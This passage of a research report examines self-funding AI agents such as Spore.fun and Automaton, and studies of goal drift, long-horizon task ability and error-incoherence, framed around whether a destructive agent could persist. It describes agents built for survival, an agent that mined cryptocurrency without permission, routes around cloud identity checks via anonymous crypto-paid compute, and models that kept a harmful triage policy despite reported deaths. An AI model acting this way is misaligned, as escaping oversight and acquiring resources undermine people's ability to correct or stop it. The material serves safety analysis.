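expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that suggest how thin an agent's profit margin can be. One builder reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. The developer of MiniMax M2.5 says the model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, which comes to about $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and model bill would have about $32 a week left for everything else. The figures come from different systems, so this is only an illustration.

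Qu and colleagues also noted in April 2026 that leading agents had scored as little as 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. That figure is out of date, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. But the index supplies the projects, so an agent does not have to find clients, collect payment or cover the cost of its failures. Fable is also a closed model, and Anthropic can cut off any agent that uses it.

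An agent needs other skills to copy itself to a new machine. The early agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested mostly failed at such tasks, and identity checks at cloud companies still hindered 2025 models. Newer models may do better. An agent can also avoid these checks by renting computing power from companies that accept cryptocurrency and don't ask who is paying.

Nearly all projects that make agents pay their own running costs use cryptocurrency, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and a program can hold a key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of both fields, disputes promoters' frequent claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the people who run the agent's server can still shut it down. Programs could already use ordinary financial services before these wallets existed.

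Qu and colleagues accept that the cost of running an agent helps explain why no fully independent one exists yet. But they argue that one narrow line of work could be enough to cover that cost, even if the agent isn't profitable at everything or all the time.

### Truth Terminal and the person who chose its posts

These projects took Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, as their example of an AI with its own fortune. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Daily Dot quoted a list of its goals from that time, which included improving itself, getting more computing power, raising $5 million from a token, writing fart jokes and planting forests. A token based on its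 posts later peaked at a valuation of about $1 billion.

*An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), a BBC feature, reports that Truth Terminal could not post without Ayrey. He tried to choose the possible answer that best matched the bot's intent, and asked for more if it was about to post something dangerous, such as a call to riot. He told the BBC that giving the bot full autonomy would be easy but "irresponsible". Daily Dot reports that he watched the bot in real time and had deleted two of its posts.

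Accounts of the token's origin differ. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that the bot issued it, while CIP describes it as a response to the bot's posts. If CIP is right, Truth Terminal became rich because other people made and traded the token, and its own contribution was entertaining posts.

### The rules of Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power for cryptocurrency, wanted to remove the human from this arrangement. They built Spore.fun as an experiment in evolution. Its slogan was that only AI should create AI, and each agent followed the same cycle:

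1. A new agent launches a meme coin, a token with no product behind it, and opens an account on X.
2. It posts to attract buyers, and pays Phala for computing power out of its own funds.
3. If its token reaches a valuation of $500,000, the program creates offspring. Each has its own wallet, a new token and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings.
4. If the token misses that target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts down and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

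The settings that changed between generations included how often an agent posted and how its prompts were written. All the agents used the same language model. They ran in a part of the processor that even the machine's owner could not read or alter, so no human could access the agents' wallet keys.

The $500,000 target measured the token's valuation, not the agent's income. Valuation is the latest price multiplied by the total number of tokens. If there are a billion tokens and the last one sold for $0.0005, the valuation is $500,000, even if buyers have paid only a small fraction of that. Brief enthusiasm from a few traders could therefore be enough for an agent to reproduce.

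### Five generations

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, about 95% of them replies to other accounts, and traced the tokens' histories on the public ledger. They also held two one-hour interviews with the developers. The study covers a single run with no comparison group, so it cannot show why one agent did better than another.

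The original agent had two offspring, known as Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six agents, four agents and one agent. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped and only the original was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072. Hu and Rong's account ends on that date, less than five months after the launch.

A population of agents lasts only if each one leaves at least one successor on average. Adam and Eve left three each, their six offspring left about 0.7 each, and the four agents in the next generation left 0.25 each. Hu and Rong attribute the decline to outside pressures, so the agents' settings may have had little to do with it. They mention a "meme-coin winter", in which traders lost interest in such tokens.

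One of those pressures came from trading bots, which watched the public wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up the initial supply at launch. Ordinary buyers got little, and the new agent lost the market it depended on. This wiped out the first round of launches. The developers then wrote a patch that spread the money across seven candidate tokens and kept the one the bots had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair to them too. A later version kept creating candidates, dropped any with suspicious buying patterns and announced a token only when its buyers looked genuine.

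Another problem was that every reply or mention went into an agent's memory and influenced what it wrote later. Trolls found that an agent would begin to use an insult if they repeated it often enough.

The agents Adam and Eve had identical code, but within about two weeks they disagreed about a developer's proposal to let the community help design their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the split to different memories and the randomness of language models, not to intent. Tong then turned their answers into separate rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch without protection against trading bots, and Eve's would accept human proposals and set aside part of their funds for running costs.

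Humans therefore played an active part. The developers wrote the defenses that kept the later generations going, turned two posts into policy, and had a switch that could terminate any agent. X could also suspend the accounts the agents relied on to find buyers. It limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools.

### How Automaton works

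Automaton is an agent that must also cover its own running costs, and it can in principle do any kind of paid work. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes a loop much like those of AutoGPT and OpenClaw. On its first run, the program creates a wallet and begins following the "genesis prompt", an instruction from the person who set it up. At each turn the model also receives the agent's balance, and it can run commands on a rented server, register web domains and make payments. Scheduled checks continue while the main loop sleeps.

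The balance also determines how the agent runs. With enough money, it uses a leading model and wakes often. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. Close to zero, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops.

An automaton can edit its own code and install new tools while it runs. Like an OpenClaw agent, it has a character file that it can rewrite. A successful automaton can rent another server, fund a new wallet, write a genesis prompt for a child agent and start it. In Spore.fun the program created offspring automatically at a threshold, but an automaton creates a child only if its model starts the process.

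Automaton is unrestricted only in that nobody approves its actions. Its constitution has three laws, which the agent cannot edit and every child agent inherits. The first prohibits harm and deception even if obeying it means shutting down, and the second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that applying words like "harm" and "genuine value" takes judgment, and that an agent about to run out of money has a reason to interpret them loosely. COAI Research also thinks current versions are probably too weak to do serious harm.

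Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* sums up the design of these agents as "Survival is the design goal, not task completion". Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such agents reduce people's ability to correct AI. He argued that they currently produce garbage instead of solving anyone's problems, and that the same design would be dangerous with much more powerful models. He also pointed out that most of these agents are not sovereign because they depend on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

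Automatons also depend on Conway. Anyone can download and change Automaton's code, but OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* explains that the servers, model access and accounting are closed services on Conway's platform. Under Qu and colleagues' classification, even a profitable automaton would be at level 2, because one company could stop it.

### Registrations, credits and earnings

Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reported that within days Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents, and that people other than its promoters had launched a token called CONWAY, which was briefly worth more than $11 million. Registration does not show that an agent ran for long or that anyone paid it.

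TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), which covers an interview with the founder, Sigil Wen, a day after the launch, reports that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes and that he had maxed out his credit cards. A human was therefore covering at least part of the agents' costs at that point. Wen was vague about which agents were making money, and argued that a profitable agent would not advertise its methods any more than a human trader would. This is plausible, but it also means that a lack of visible profits cannot count against his claim.

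*Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, is one of the few detailed accounts of an agent on Conway's platform. It is written in the voice of the agent, Fortune Cat, which had run for more than 230 hours and had $7.61 left. The post lists technical articles as the agent's main source of income but gives no earnings, and it ends with a request for tips from readers. Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. These were short-lived workers for single tasks, so they were more like AutoGPT's helpers than independent descendants.

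Automaton pays through x402, a system that lets software make small purchases with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls x402 the most widely deployed system of its kind. In early 2026 BeInCrypto reported that activity on several services supporting these payments had fallen more than 80% from its peak, and quoted an analyst as saying that "the demand really isn't here yet".

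Bitquery, which analyzes blockchain data, counted 18.3 million x402 payments worth $2.6 billion across five networks in August. A single contract that moves funds between networks handled 88% of the money. Agents on two networks, Base and Polygon, made about 70% of the payments but moved a total of only about $57,000, or less than half a cent per payment. At $1 an hour per agent, $57,000 would keep about 77 agents running for the month. Automatons register on Base, so if thousands of them were still buying all their computing power through x402 there, this figure should have been much larger. They may have paid in other ways or run very cheaply, but more likely few were still active.

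Builders of other self-funding agents have published similar results:

- agenthustler, in *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, describes an agent that woke every two hours to build and promote products. It earned nothing in its first 23 days and $6.74 by day 41.
- Tosh, in *How I Built an AI Agent That Runs 24/7*, told an agent to make $20,000 in 30 days. By day 12 it had written more than 160 articles and made nothing.
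- Koylan, in *Zero to Hero*, tells the story of an agent that had run for about six months and made 31 products in its first 50 work cycles. Its balance was $0.00.

An agent that has run for six months with no money must have had someone else paying for it. These accounts come from builders, who may be more likely to publish a funny failure or a big success than an ordinary result. Wen may also be right that some profitable agents go unreported. But if self-funding were common, there should be more evidence of it.

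Automaton was still attracting interest about three months after its release, when SourcePulse's *automaton* page showed 4,524 GitHub stars, up 214 in a month. The code had last changed a month earlier, though, and the site rated the developers' responsiveness as inactive.

### What survival selected for

A shutdown rule is supposed to separate capable agents from incapable ones. How long an agent lasts also depends on how much it starts with and how much it spends. If its costs are higher than its income, then

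time left = balance / (hourly cost − hourly income)

An agent with $600 and no income lasts 25 days if it costs $1 an hour to run, and more than five months if it costs 16 cents an hour. One way to survive is therefore to do almost nothing, and Automaton moves an agent in that direction when its balance is low.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes, second-hand, a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five ran out of money. The sixth, nicknamed Sami, was reportedly still running after five months because it had found freelance work. If so, it came closer to supporting itself by ordinary work than any automaton with a published record. But its survival alone does not prove that it supported itself, and Enterprise DNA gives no accounts of Sami's income and spending.

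In Spore.fun, survival depended mainly on human speculators. They put a lot of money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost immediately after launch, before either agent could have done much to earn it. Hu and Rong conclude that hype had a stronger effect than any trait in the agents' original design. All the agents shared one model and nearly the same code, so there was little difference in skill to select for. The original agent had the advantage of being first and giving the project its name. At $1 an hour, its wallet could have paid for about 13 years of running time, so one successful token could have kept it going long after its posts stopped attracting anyone.

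RNWY's *Dead AI Agent Tokens* concludes that about 90% of the agent tokens launched on one platform since November 2024 are dead. It bases this on a comparison of the more than 17,000 tokens launched with the roughly 1,750 that an industry tracker still follows. The estimate is rough because a tracker may omit tokens that people still trade.

Attracting attention is a skill that an agent with a harmful goal could use to raise money or recruit people. To show that an agent had this skill, researchers would need to compare agents that started with the same publicity and see whether some consistently raised more money, but Spore.fun never offered that comparison.

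Pressure to earn could also make agents more harmful. Qu and colleagues warn that if fraud or spam pays better than honest work, an agent may move toward it even if its builder never intended that. Agents may also seek resources without this pressure. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training.

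### The self-funding agents on the four tests

Spore.fun's agents kept the same basic goal because the program enforced it. The model's output could not change the rules for launching, reproducing and shutting down. The parts that depended on the model were much less stable, as the trolls and the split between Adam and Eve showed. Automaton leaves more to the model, since an agent can rewrite its code and its description of itself.

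When trading bots blocked the launches, the developers found a way around them. The freelance-style agents did more by themselves. Making 31 products is a better attempt at *finding a new route* than ChaosGPT's return to Google, but none is known to have made money. Sami may have passed this test, if the story is accurate.

The original Spore.fun agent gained $114,072, whereas ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun obtained no money. That sum could have bought a lot of computing power, but there is no sign that it made the agent better at attracting buyers or keeping its descendants going. Each generation after the third was smaller than the one before. The post about the automaton Fortune Cat gives no earnings, so it is not evidence of a gain either.

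That original agent also came closest to keeping itself running. It was still active after nearly five months in a system where agents paid for their own computing power. But it needed Phala's machines, X's permission and developers who chose not to use their off switch. Its offspring did not make it harder to stop, because they depended on the same companies and all shut down before it did.

None of these projects gave its agents a destructive goal. A self-funding agent with such a goal would have to divide its time and money between the goal and its own upkeep, which ChaosGPT did not have to do because its operator paid the bills. A shutdown rule like Automaton's checks only the agent's balance, so the agent would survive more easily if it abandoned the goal and spent all its time selling tokens.

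## Whether an agent keeps its goal over a long run

Goal drift is the movement of an agent's behavior away from the goal it was given. It can happen while the goal is still in the agent's instructions, so researchers measure it by what the agent does. In experiments from early 2026, newer models, including an open-weight one, kept to a goal for a whole run even when messages urged them to abandon it, but several drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. All these models still had their refusal behavior, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent like ChaosGPT.

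### A portfolio as a measure of drift

The most detailed evidence comes from a stock-trading simulation that Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built for *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. A model manages a fictional fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and growth forecasts, looks up emissions, and buys and sells stocks. Stocks that serve one goal work against the other, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following.

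The agent also receives news and emails that push it toward the other goal. A pension trustee might write that the fund's environmental restrictions have left retirees short of money. None of the messages contains an order to change goals, but once the agent starts to drift, it gets praise for the shift.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reused the simulation and scored each step with this formula:

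drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in goal-serving stocks − money in opposing stocks) / total budget

If 80 of 100 units are in goal-serving stocks and 20 are in opposing ones, the fraction is (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6, and drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Drift is 0 when all the money is in goal-serving stocks and 1 when all of it is in opposing ones. The score describes the portfolio at one moment, so an agent that sells its opposing stocks can return to 0. Arike and colleagues used a cumulative score, in which early mistakes continue to count, and compared it with the same model's behavior without pressure, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

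### From large drift to almost none

Arike and colleagues tested four closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, on 20 random versions of the simulation. When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Their final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Most of this drift disappeared when the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other. ChaosGPT's instructions were much less clear than these because they gave it five partly conflicting goals.

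In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, detect by itself when the fund had grown large enough, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. The models tended to drift more by inaction than by action, often buying the right new stocks but keeping old ones they should have sold.

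About a year later, Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test with GPT-4o mini and newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Each had the goal of maximizing profit for 30 steps, with even more explicit instructions than before and 10 random versions of the simulation. GPT-4o mini drifted again. The newer models, including the open-weight Qwen3-235B, showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

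### Holding a goal or following a pattern

An agent that buys profitable stocks for 30 quarters may be following its instructions every time, or it may be continuing the pattern in its own record. The pressure test cannot distinguish the two because both lead to the same purchases. They lead to different purchases only when the record and the instructions conflict.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by altering the record. In one version, they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. This kept the instructions just as far back but removed the examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. In another, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless examples. These results suggest that the pattern in the record matters more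 than its length, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. The instructions still set profit as the goal, and each model continued for another 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift, although they had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B praised a clean-energy holding for "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability". The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognized the correct goal but struggled to restore the portfolio. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most models' results also varied a lot between runs. Error-incoherence measures this kind of inconsistency, which is separate from drift.

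In the goal-switching test, Qwen3-235B also had trouble moving from the temporary goal of low emissions to the final goal of profit. In one run, it correctly wrote that the profit phase had begun and called two of its low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell, although its instructions required it to move all its money to the best stocks. When it continued from GPT-4o mini's record of the same task, it sometimes kept cutting emissions after the temporary phase had ended.

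In a third test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its instructed goal to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too. In one transcript, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". The history of pursuing profit may not be the only reason some models failed to switch, because the messages in the second phase also pushed toward profit. Qwen3-235B had resisted pressure in the first test, but that pressure pushed the opposite way.

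In both the last 10 steps and the takeover, Qwen3-235B continued the behavior in its recent record. It probably wasn't protecting its old goal in the last 10 steps, because in the takeover it abandoned its assigned goal for one that another model had been pursuing. Continuing recent behavior isn't enough for a persistent optimizer, which may need to stop doing something that has worked for weeks when circumstances change.

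A model's general obedience did not predict whether it would keep its goal over a long run. When the standing instructions set one goal and a user's message set the opposite one, Qwen3-235B followed the standing instructions more often than every other model except the two newer GPTs. A builder who checks that an agent obeys its character file on the first day therefore learns little about what it will do after a month of accumulated records.

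### What this means for hobbyist agents

Hobbyist agents often change models during a run. MJ Rathbun's operator rotated between several companies' models, and an automaton switches to a cheaper model when its money runs low. If the automaton later earns enough to switch back, the better model continues from the record the cheaper one left. The takeover experiment suggests that such switches could pass one model's drift to the next, even if the next model would have kept the goal on its own.

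Old notes could have the same effect. An OpenClaw agent reads its memory files in later sessions, so after a week of notes about an unimportant side project, it may conclude that the project is its job. Menon and colleagues gave the new models a full transcript of the earlier steps, but a page of notes contains far fewer examples to imitate, so its effect could be weaker. It could also be stronger if the notes present the mistaken goal as a settled decision.

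Good records may help in the same way. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced, although the individual differences were usually not statistically significant.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates "commitment drift", in which the goal is missing from the text the model later receives, from "binding drift", in which the goal is there but the model no longer connects it to the right object. In binding drift, an agent working to repair one program might start editing another. A scaffold that inserts the goal at every step prevents commitment drift but not necessarily binding drift.

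Drift also depends on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent sorted patients in an emergency room queue. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini in this simulation, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. This may be because sorting a queue involves fewer tools and choices than managing a portfolio. An agent on the open internet has many more choices than in either simulation, and often has no clearly correct next step.

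### Goals that conflict with a model's training

A destructive goal could be harder for an agent to keep because it conflicts with the values that developers train into most models. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested a mild version of this conflict. They gave coding agents a rule in a standing instruction file, then assigned 12 programming tasks in a row. In one experiment, the rule favored speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code argued for the checks. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favored security and the comments argued for speed, the model showed little drift.

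Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar imbalance in two of the three conflicts that Saebo and colleagues tested. Grok Code Fast 1 did not, and in one experiment it drifted away from privacy. All three models are closed, and the rules were much less extreme than an instruction to hurt people. Still, the results suggest that ordinary text, such as the many accounts of victims an agent would read while researching a weapon's effects, could gradually pull an unmodified model away from a harmful goal.

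In the emergency room simulation, by contrast, agents had to put insured patients first, however sick the others were. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agents received reports of deaths and warnings about criminal charges. Most of the newer models, including Qwen3-235B, still kept to the goal for 45 steps. This is one of the closest tests of a harmful goal over a long run, and safety training did not reliably pull the models away from it. But unlike a goal such as destroying humanity, the policy came with a stated business reason, the hospital's financial stability, so the models may have treated it as an ordinary instruction from an employer.

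### How long open-weight agents can work usefully

An agent can keep its goal and still fail to achieve it. A common measure of ability on long tasks is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can run unattended. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear test of success, unlike the goals of most of the agents described earlier.

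Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If that lag held, open-weight models would have reached the same level around July. This is an extrapolation, because METR's update log through May 2026 lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, which it added in November 2025. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its tests may no longer separate the best models well.

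Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the tests used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score on a general index that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private-test figure may be a better guide to unfamiliar work.

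Simulated businesses are closer to a self-funding agent's task, because there is no point at which the task is complete and early mistakes keep costing money. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run online stores for a simulated year. The agents had to find products, bargain with suppliers, avoid frauds and keep enough cash to pay their bills. Each model had five runs. The table shows the best closed model and some of the ten that Fan and colleagues count as open-weight.

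| Model | Average assets at year's end | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | ¥1,431,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2, "high" setting | ¥301,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K3 | ¥265,000 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | ¥190,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 4 of 5 |

Seven of the ten open-weight entries made money. Each new Qwen version earned more than the one before, from almost nothing for Qwen3.5-Plus to more than four times the starting money for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so Qwen's first place among the open-weight models deserves some caution. That ranking doesn't affect the broader result that several companies' open-weight models can run a simulated business for a year without collapsing.

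The agents were worse at learning from experience during the year. When the record grew too long, the scaffold deleted old parts of it but always kept the instructions, so no agent lost the text of its goal. Agents could save up to 20 notes that the scaffold would not delete, but only 2.1% of their actions involved these notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one. When agents bought the same item from the same honest supplier again, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a better price over the year. For 17 of the 18, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of concluded negotiations late in the year than early in it. The best agents gained money over time, which is part of what a persistent optimizer must do, but most agents did not get better at the work.

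Agents did worse in a harder simulation, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which they ran a software startup for 500 days with $1 million in starting cash. Only three models, all closed, finished with more money than they started with, and a fixed-rule program with no language model beat them all. Customers' preferences and competitors kept changing, and the effects of a bad decision could take weeks to appear. Chen and colleagues found that most agents could use the tools correctly but struggled to sustain a coherent strategy.

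A growing record can also make an agent less accurate. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested eight open-weight models with reasoning turned off or minimized, and found that their accuracy fell as the text they had to process grew longer. Hobbyists who run smaller models at home may face this problem sooner, though a model that reasons before each action might do better.

Long runs outside these tests are harder to interpret. *Kimi K3*, by the model's developer Moonshot AI, describes tests in which the model had up to 24 hours to speed up code for graphics chips by itself. The agent could measure the speed of each new version and see at once whether it had improved. Long-running hobbyist agents such as Koylan's and Fortune Cat had no such measure of progress, and neither builder reported measuring whether the agent's actions still served its original goal.

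### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here includes a long run by a model without refusals, and none seems to have measured drift in an agent with an openly destructive goal. Lermen and colleagues gave modified models only short harmful tasks, and nobody scored ChaosGPT's drift.

Fafuła's stock-market experiment shows that removing refusals can change how far ahead a model looks, but not in the same way for every model. The original Qwen model chose a time frame of one week for about 95% of its bets, while the abliterated version did so for only about 55% and chose two or four weeks for the rest. Both Gemma versions almost always chose one week. The experiment doesn't test whether a model keeps its goal over a long run, because the abliterated models never saw the results of their earlier bets.

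It is hard to guess whether an uncensored model would keep a harmful goal for longer than the original. It might if the values that pulled GPT-5 mini back toward security depend on the same part of a model as its refusals. If those values are separate from refusals, the uncensored model would agree to the goal at the start and drift away from it later. If drift comes mainly from imitating the record, removing refusals may make little difference. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by running an original model and its uncensored version through the same long simulation, first with a harmless goal and then with a harmful one.

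## Whether agents fail consistently or at random

Two agents can fail at a task equally often, one by repeating the same mistake and the other by making a different mistake each time. This matters for a destructive agent because a long plan needs many actions that fit together. Hägele and colleagues found that language models' errors become less consistent the longer the models reason or act. They see this as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Several critics accept the main measurement but dispute how much it reveals about dangerous AI.

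### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians divide the average squared error of repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

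Suppose the right answer is 1.

| Answers given | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the answers are right on average even though each one is wrong. The ratio describes the kind of error regardless of its size, so a system that is almost never wrong can score close to 1 and a useless one can score 0.

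This has an odd consequence for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the agent passes in a share *p* of its attempts. Then bias² is (1 − *p*)², variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two add up to 1 − *p*. Dividing gives

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is therefore the success rate. Over many tests, error-incoherence is low when the agent always fails the same few and high when it fails many of them, each only occasionally.

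### Longer runs and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 500 real programming problems from SWE-Bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On the programming problems, it worked as an agent in a simple loop, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour.

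Across all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the programming problems, the total error rate also rose, but not simply because the agents faced problems they could never solve. Error-incoherence on a single test equals the success rate on that test, so a typical failure on a longer problem was on a test that the same agent passed more often in its other attempts than the tests it failed on shorter problems.

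Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty, rather than length, might explain why longer answers are more incoherent. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think this is because a larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct mistakes.

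Averaging o4-mini's answers also helped. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the second row of the table above, averaging five independent answers would reduce variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.17. A scaffold could do something similar by generating five plans and choosing the most common one, but it can't do this for actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

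On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were more incoherent, because bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. A hobbyist who switches to a larger model can expect fewer errors, but those that remain on difficult tasks may be no more consistent.

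### A model that imitates an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that repeatedly adjusts numbers to reach the best possible value. Their optimizer took fixed-length steps downhill toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict the next step from the current position. Each model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions.

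Every model's errors became more incoherent as the run went on. Small models lost the path early and stalled, which limited how far their endpoints scattered. Larger models followed the path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

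The experiment is relevant to persistent optimizers because the model had only one goal and received no messages urging it to do anything else. Even then, the model had more trouble reaching the goal than learning where it was. But the largest model had fewer than 8 million weights, while a typical hobbyist model has 8 billion, and it had no way to check its progress. It also made the same prediction every time it was in the same position, so the scatter came from the different starting points, not chance.

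In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias toward a wrong goal. The small models were aiming for the lowest point but missed it because they couldn't follow the path. RobertM therefore thinks the experiment provides almost no evidence about a highly capable AI with a harmful aim. This seems right for the small models, though the experiment still shows that a system can have the right target and be unreliable at reaching it.

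### What the critics dispute

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests a confused agent that can't get much done. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet it is hardly ever wrong by much. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the nearly perfect model would still be reassuring, because any wrong goals it pursued would vary from run to run.

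RobertM also thinks the paper's summary overstated the results on model size. In most of the experiments, larger models were about as coherent as smaller ones or more so. Gemma 3's errors became more coherent with size in four of five groups of questions. The researcher answered that two of the paper's three comparisons linked greater intelligence to more incoherent errors. But one of those two was the toy optimizer, and the other was Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The six often disagreed with one another. The third comparison, of actual language models, had mixed results.

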